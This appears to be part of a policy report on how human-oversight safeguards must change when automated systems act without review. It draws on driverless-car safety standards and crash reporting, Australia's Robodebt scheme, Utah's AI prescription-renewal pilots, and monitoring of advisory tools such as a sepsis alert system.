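| Prior approval | A pause, an independent judge and a manageable workload | Fails | Nobody sees the output before it takes effect. Evidence of safety before release, firm limits on what the system may do, and human decisions on difficult cases have to replace it |
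| Explanations | A reader who can act on them | If altered | No officer reads them before the decision, so they must help the affected person contest it and help investigators find faults |
| Warnings | Someone who is paying attention and has time to respond | Fails | Nobody is watching, so the system has to slow down, stop or refer the case by itself |
| Stop control | Someone who notices the problem in time, and a safe state | If altered | The system must detect problems and reach a safe state by itself, and the operator must be able to halt every copy |
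| Accuracy and bias testing | Test conditions that match actual use | If altered | Tests must measure the system alone, because no reviewer will correct its errors |
| Logs | None of the four conditions | Unchanged | A record of the input, software version and output is just as useful when nobody approved the output |
| Operating limits | A way to recognise the limit, and a safe state beyond it | If altered | No user is there to apply limits from a manual, so the system must detect and obey them |
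| In-service monitoring | A way to learn of errors, and enough people to examine them | If altered | Reviewers' corrections no longer reveal errors, so the organisation must check samples and outcomes |
| Incident reporting | Someone who notices an incident and reports it | If altered | The company must look for incidents itself and report less serious ones |
| Appeal | Someone who knows about the decision, a reviewer with time, and a harm that people can undo | If altered for loans or benefits, fails for injuries | The review must be easy to reach and quick enough to help. For injuries, compensation has to replace it |

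When a system moves from recommending decisions to making them, its explanations need different content because they have a different reader. A loan officer wants to know whether a recommendation to refuse is sound, while the applicant wants to know which fact to challenge. Telling her that her payment history lowered her score doesn't help much. If the refusal letter gives the missed payment and the address attached to it, she can reply that she has never lived there.

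A stop control can be dangerous if switching the system off doesn't leave it in a safe state. A bank can switch off its model and let applications wait, but a car travelling at 130 km/h can't just switch off. At Level 4, where no driver is standing by to take over, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition instead. A control that halts a whole fleet can also be dangerous, because thousands of cars stopping at once could block ambulances.

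Average accuracy matters less once nobody corrects individual errors. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 2% of 9,000 applicants from one group and 6% of 1,000 from another. The overall rate is only 2.4%, but applicants in the smaller group are wrongly refused three times as often. A loan officer reviewing the decisions might have reduced that difference or made it worse. Without that review, the difference reaches applicants unchanged, so the bank has to measure it before release.

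In 2020, the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS reports that disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected. An external advisory group existed but had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The government abandoned the calculated grades within days of publishing them.

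Appeals reveal only some errors, since most people don't appeal. If a model wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 5% of them appeal, even a perfect appeals office corrects only 50 cases. The office can do more good by checking whether the same fault affected the other 950.

### A car fault that no driver can correct

Carmakers already have a formal way to account for the loss of a driver's help. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, requires engineers to rate each hazard on three scales. Severity goes up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure goes up to E4, for situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability depends on how many drivers, or other people involved, could avoid the harm by reacting, and ranges from C1, where at least 99% could, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

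Together, the three ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. The standard uses a table, but when every rating is 1 or more, adding them gives the same result. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

Suppose a fault stops an adaptive cruise control from slowing down for traffic ahead. A crash at motorway speed could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Drivers follow other cars for much of the time, so the exposure is E4. If nearly every driver would see the gap closing and brake, the controllability is C1. The total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the hazard is rated ASIL B.

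If the same fault occurs in a car with no driver, no one can brake, so controllability becomes C3. The speed and traffic are the same, so the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and the hazard rates ASIL D.

The higher rating changes the engineering in several ways:

- **Hardware.** The target for dangerous random failures falls from one in 10 million hours of operation to one in 100 million. The design must also detect or otherwise cover at least 99% of the faults that could cause the hazard on their own, up from 90%.
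- **Software.** At ASIL B, the standard strongly recommends tests that exercise every branch of the program. At ASIL D, it adds tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.
- **Design documents.** Engineers should describe the design in a structured notation, because ordinary prose leaves more room for misunderstanding.
- **Assessment.** The people who assess the result must be independent of the department that developed it, including its management and budget.

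A manufacturer can also meet ASIL D by combining two sufficiently independent ASIL B systems, such as two brake controllers. They would need separate power supplies, for instance, because otherwise one blown fuse could disable both.

Even raising the rating to ASIL D may not fully restore the safety lost by removing the driver. If she would have prevented a crash after 99 of 100 faults, removing her makes each fault up to a hundred times as likely to cause harm, while the hardware target becomes only ten times stricter. This comparison is rough because the target covers random hardware failures, and nobody can quantify the benefit of better software tests in the same way.

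The rating is also only as reliable as the assumption about the driver. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots when it designed MCAS, software that could push down the nose of the 737 MAX. In a 2019 report, the NTSB found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to recognise and counter it. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and 346 people died when two aircraft crashed after that sensor gave false readings. The EDPS adds that pilots had received too little information and training to override the system confidently. A carmaker that claims C1 for a Level 2 fault should have evidence about drivers who have used the system for a month, since by then they pay less attention.

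ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software worked as designed, but its designers hadn't prepared it for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but still aren't good enough. A driverless car needs to satisfy both standards because it has no driver to help with either kind of problem.

### What companies have to report after a crash

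The US regulator NHTSA has altered one safeguard, crash reporting, for driverless cars. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets one list of reportable crashes for Level 2 systems and a longer one for automated driving systems. Both lists also include crashes in which the system switched off less than 30 seconds beforehand.

| What happened in the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
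| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | No report | Report within five days |
| None of these, but damage probably exceeded $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |
| Less damage, and the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | No report | Report the following month |
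| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the car | No report | No report |

If a Level 2 car scrapes a concrete post and causes $600 of damage, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it. If a driverless taxi does the same, the company must report it by the 15th of the following month, or within five days of learning of the crash if the taxi needs towing.

These extra reports make sense because a minor crash provides more evidence about a system that was driving alone. When a Level 2 car hits a post, the driver may have been steering badly or overriding the system, and she can usually describe what happened, while an empty taxi has nobody inside to do so. Small crashes are also more common than deadly ones, so they can reveal a fault sooner. The order places the reporting duty on companies that operate driverless cars as well as on those that make them.

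A test car with a safety driver counts as an ADS under the order if its system is meant to drive without one. Uber's car in Tempe would therefore have fallen under the longer list, even though a person was supposed to be supervising it. According to NHTSA, some companies reported Level 2 systems as ADS under earlier versions of the order, and others reported ADS as Level 2. If those errors remain in the data, comparing the two kinds of system could be misleading.

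The order's main weakness is that it covers only crashes. A company doesn't have to report a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. It also has to report a crash only after learning of it, including from the news or a customer's complaint, so a carmaker that receives little data from its cars may report fewer crashes than one that receives a lot. The report form includes whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for, but the company may ask NHTSA to keep that answer confidential. Outsiders may then be unable to tell whether the car crashed inside or outside those conditions.

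### How Robodebt removed officers' checks

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an attempt to carry over a safeguard failed. Before the scheme began, the welfare agency already compared the income people reported with their tax records, but it treated a difference only as a reason to investigate. Officers looked into about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for payslips before deciding whether someone owed money.

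From 2016, the agency automated most of this work. The system sent letters asking people to explain the difference online, and the agency no longer routinely obtained the payslips. If people didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, the system divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. By the end of that year, it was starting about 20,000 cases a week.

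Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had underreported her income by A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. An officer with her payslips would have seen the error at once.

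Automation reversed the result of the do-nothing test. Under the old process, a person had no debt if the officer did nothing, but under Robodebt a recipient who did nothing could end up with one. The agency in effect relied on recipients to check its calculations, but many no longer had payslips from jobs they had left years earlier, and some never received the letter. The staff still responsible for reviewing notices had volume targets to meet.

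Appeals helped some individuals but didn't stop the scheme. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney repeatedly found that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge these decisions in a higher tribunal, and decisions at that level weren't normally published, so other recipients couldn't rely on them. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. In 2020, it promised to refund A$721 million.

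Robodebt's averaging method had no legal basis, so better review alone wouldn't have made the scheme acceptable. The royal commission's 2023 report called it "neither fair nor legal". But the agency could have discovered the method's errors before launch by running it on old cases that officers had already settled with payslips. This test would have measured the new process without the officers' corrections, as the table above recommends.

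### Utah's staged removal of review

Utah is trying to remove human review gradually. The company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions. It checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose, and it doesn't handle controlled substances.

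State and federal law don't ordinarily let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements for a pilot with Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12.

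The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases. Utah has since approved a similar pilot by Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels to new patients. The table lists Nolla's terms as reported in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

| Phase | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews each case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
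| A doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, but the signed agreement requires review for only 250 patients in all. Because the programme covers about 190 drugs, the first phase might include only one or two patients per drug. Nolla's 100 patients share eight medicines, or about 12 patients for each.

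In Baum and Laux's terms, doctors are gates in the first phase and can only correct the system's future behaviour in the later ones. The agreement still gives individual patients some protection in those later phases. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic must also log each step of the system's decisions and send the state monthly reports that include complaints and any harm it learns of.

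Utah has also changed who is accountable for a renewal. A renewal may carry the name of a doctor who never spoke to the patient, but the state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber. This protection is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. Injured patients can still sue Doctronic.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports Doctronic's first results, which cover five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors judged 31% of the system's clinical referrals overly cautious.

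Out of every 100 requests, the system working alone would have renewed about six or seven prescriptions that the first doctor wanted to know more about. In about two of those cases, neither doctor was satisfied. Asking for more information doesn't mean that a renewal would have harmed the patient, and doctors often disagree. But the people running the pilot need to understand these cases before they remove the doctors.

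The review method behind the 97% figure favored the AI. A second doctor examined the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, which could only raise the rate of agreement. Nobody reported a second review of the renewals that the first doctor had accepted, although doctors can accept a wrong recommendation because the AI made it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. The state has begun an independent review, which would be most useful if some doctors decided on the renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation.

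The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

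Even if none of the first phase's 250 patients had a harmful error, we could only be 95% confident that such errors affect at most about 1.2% of patients, by the formula used earlier for road deaths. Doctronic's founders have spoken of tens of thousands of users in the first year. With an error rate of 1.2%, up to 240 of 20,000 patients could have a harmful renewal. If the next 1,000 patients also had none, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 48 of 20,000.

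Sampling in the final phase can miss rare errors altogether. If the system makes 20 harmful errors in a month and doctors review 5% of renewals at random, they have about a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Reviewing 10% reduces that chance to about 12%. Reviewing a larger share of renewals would help for medicines where a mistake is most dangerous, such as blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list.

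The phases also depend on the system staying the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overly cautious. The change may help patients, but reviews of the cautious version would be weaker evidence about the new one. After a significant update, doctors should again review at least some renewals before they go out.

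Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with its system, but defines the phases by number of patients. It doesn't state what rate of agreement is high enough to move to the next phase. Two of Utah's newer pilots, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay. This is better because a system must perform well, not just serve enough patients, before it gets less oversight.

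In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, complaining that the board had learned of it only after the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The state kept the programme but dropped two drugs from it. In October 2026, doctors still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot therefore provides some evidence about how the AI works when doctors check its renewals first, but none yet about how it works without them.

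### Applying limits and monitoring to advice

Some safeguards developed for automation would also improve systems that only advise. Operating limits are the clearest example. The designers of a driverless car have to define where it can drive, while the makers of advisory tools often leave users to recognise when the advice is unreliable. A loan model may have learned from very few applicants who recently moved from abroad, yet still give such an applicant a score that looks as precise as any other. It would be safer for the tool to recognise these applicants and give no recommendation, so that the loan officer assesses the file without first seeing a score she may find hard to ignore.

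The EDPS recommends that systems halt or change their behaviour in conditions they aren't equipped for and tell the user clearly. One of its examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which advised patients in Britain. According to the EDPS, the health regulator raised concerns in 2018 that the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. Patients made the final decision about whether to see a doctor, but they used the tool because they couldn't judge their symptoms themselves. Advice to people in this position needs strict limits, such as immediately referring anyone who reports chest pain.

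The EDPS also proposes that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations should presume the tool is automated and oversee it accordingly. In Durham, England, police used software called HART from 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the software. Under this proposal, the police would have had to monitor HART's errors as if it made the decisions alone, rather than rely on officers to catch them.

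Monitoring can reveal problems that the developer's tests missed. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked a widely used tool that warned American hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the hospital they studied, it missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It performed much worse than the developer had reported. The tool only advised staff, but those who relied on it could still have overlooked patients with sepsis and spent much of their time on false alarms.

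To monitor an advisory tool, a hospital needs to record what the tool recommended, what the doctor decided and what happened to the patient. Measuring how often doctors agree with the tool isn't enough, because both can be wrong. The hospital can also compare cases decided with and without the tool, and repeat the comparison after the developer updates the tool or the hospital starts treating different kinds of patients.

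Incident reporting would also need to change. When a doctor follows bad advice, the hospital may record only a doctor's error. The American crash order avoids a similar problem by requiring a report if the system was active shortly before the crash, whoever was at fault. A hospital could report serious harm whenever the tool had advised on the case, and investigators could then determine whether the advice contributed. Software that the FDA exempts from device regulation is also exempt from the agency's rules on reporting harm from medical devices.

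An advisory tool can usually reach a safe state more easily than an automated car, because it can stop giving advice and leave the decision to the person. But this works only if the person can still decide well without it. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their centres had introduced it than before. If that drop reflects lost skill, a hospital that wants to be able to switch its software off should have doctors regularly work without it and check how well they do.
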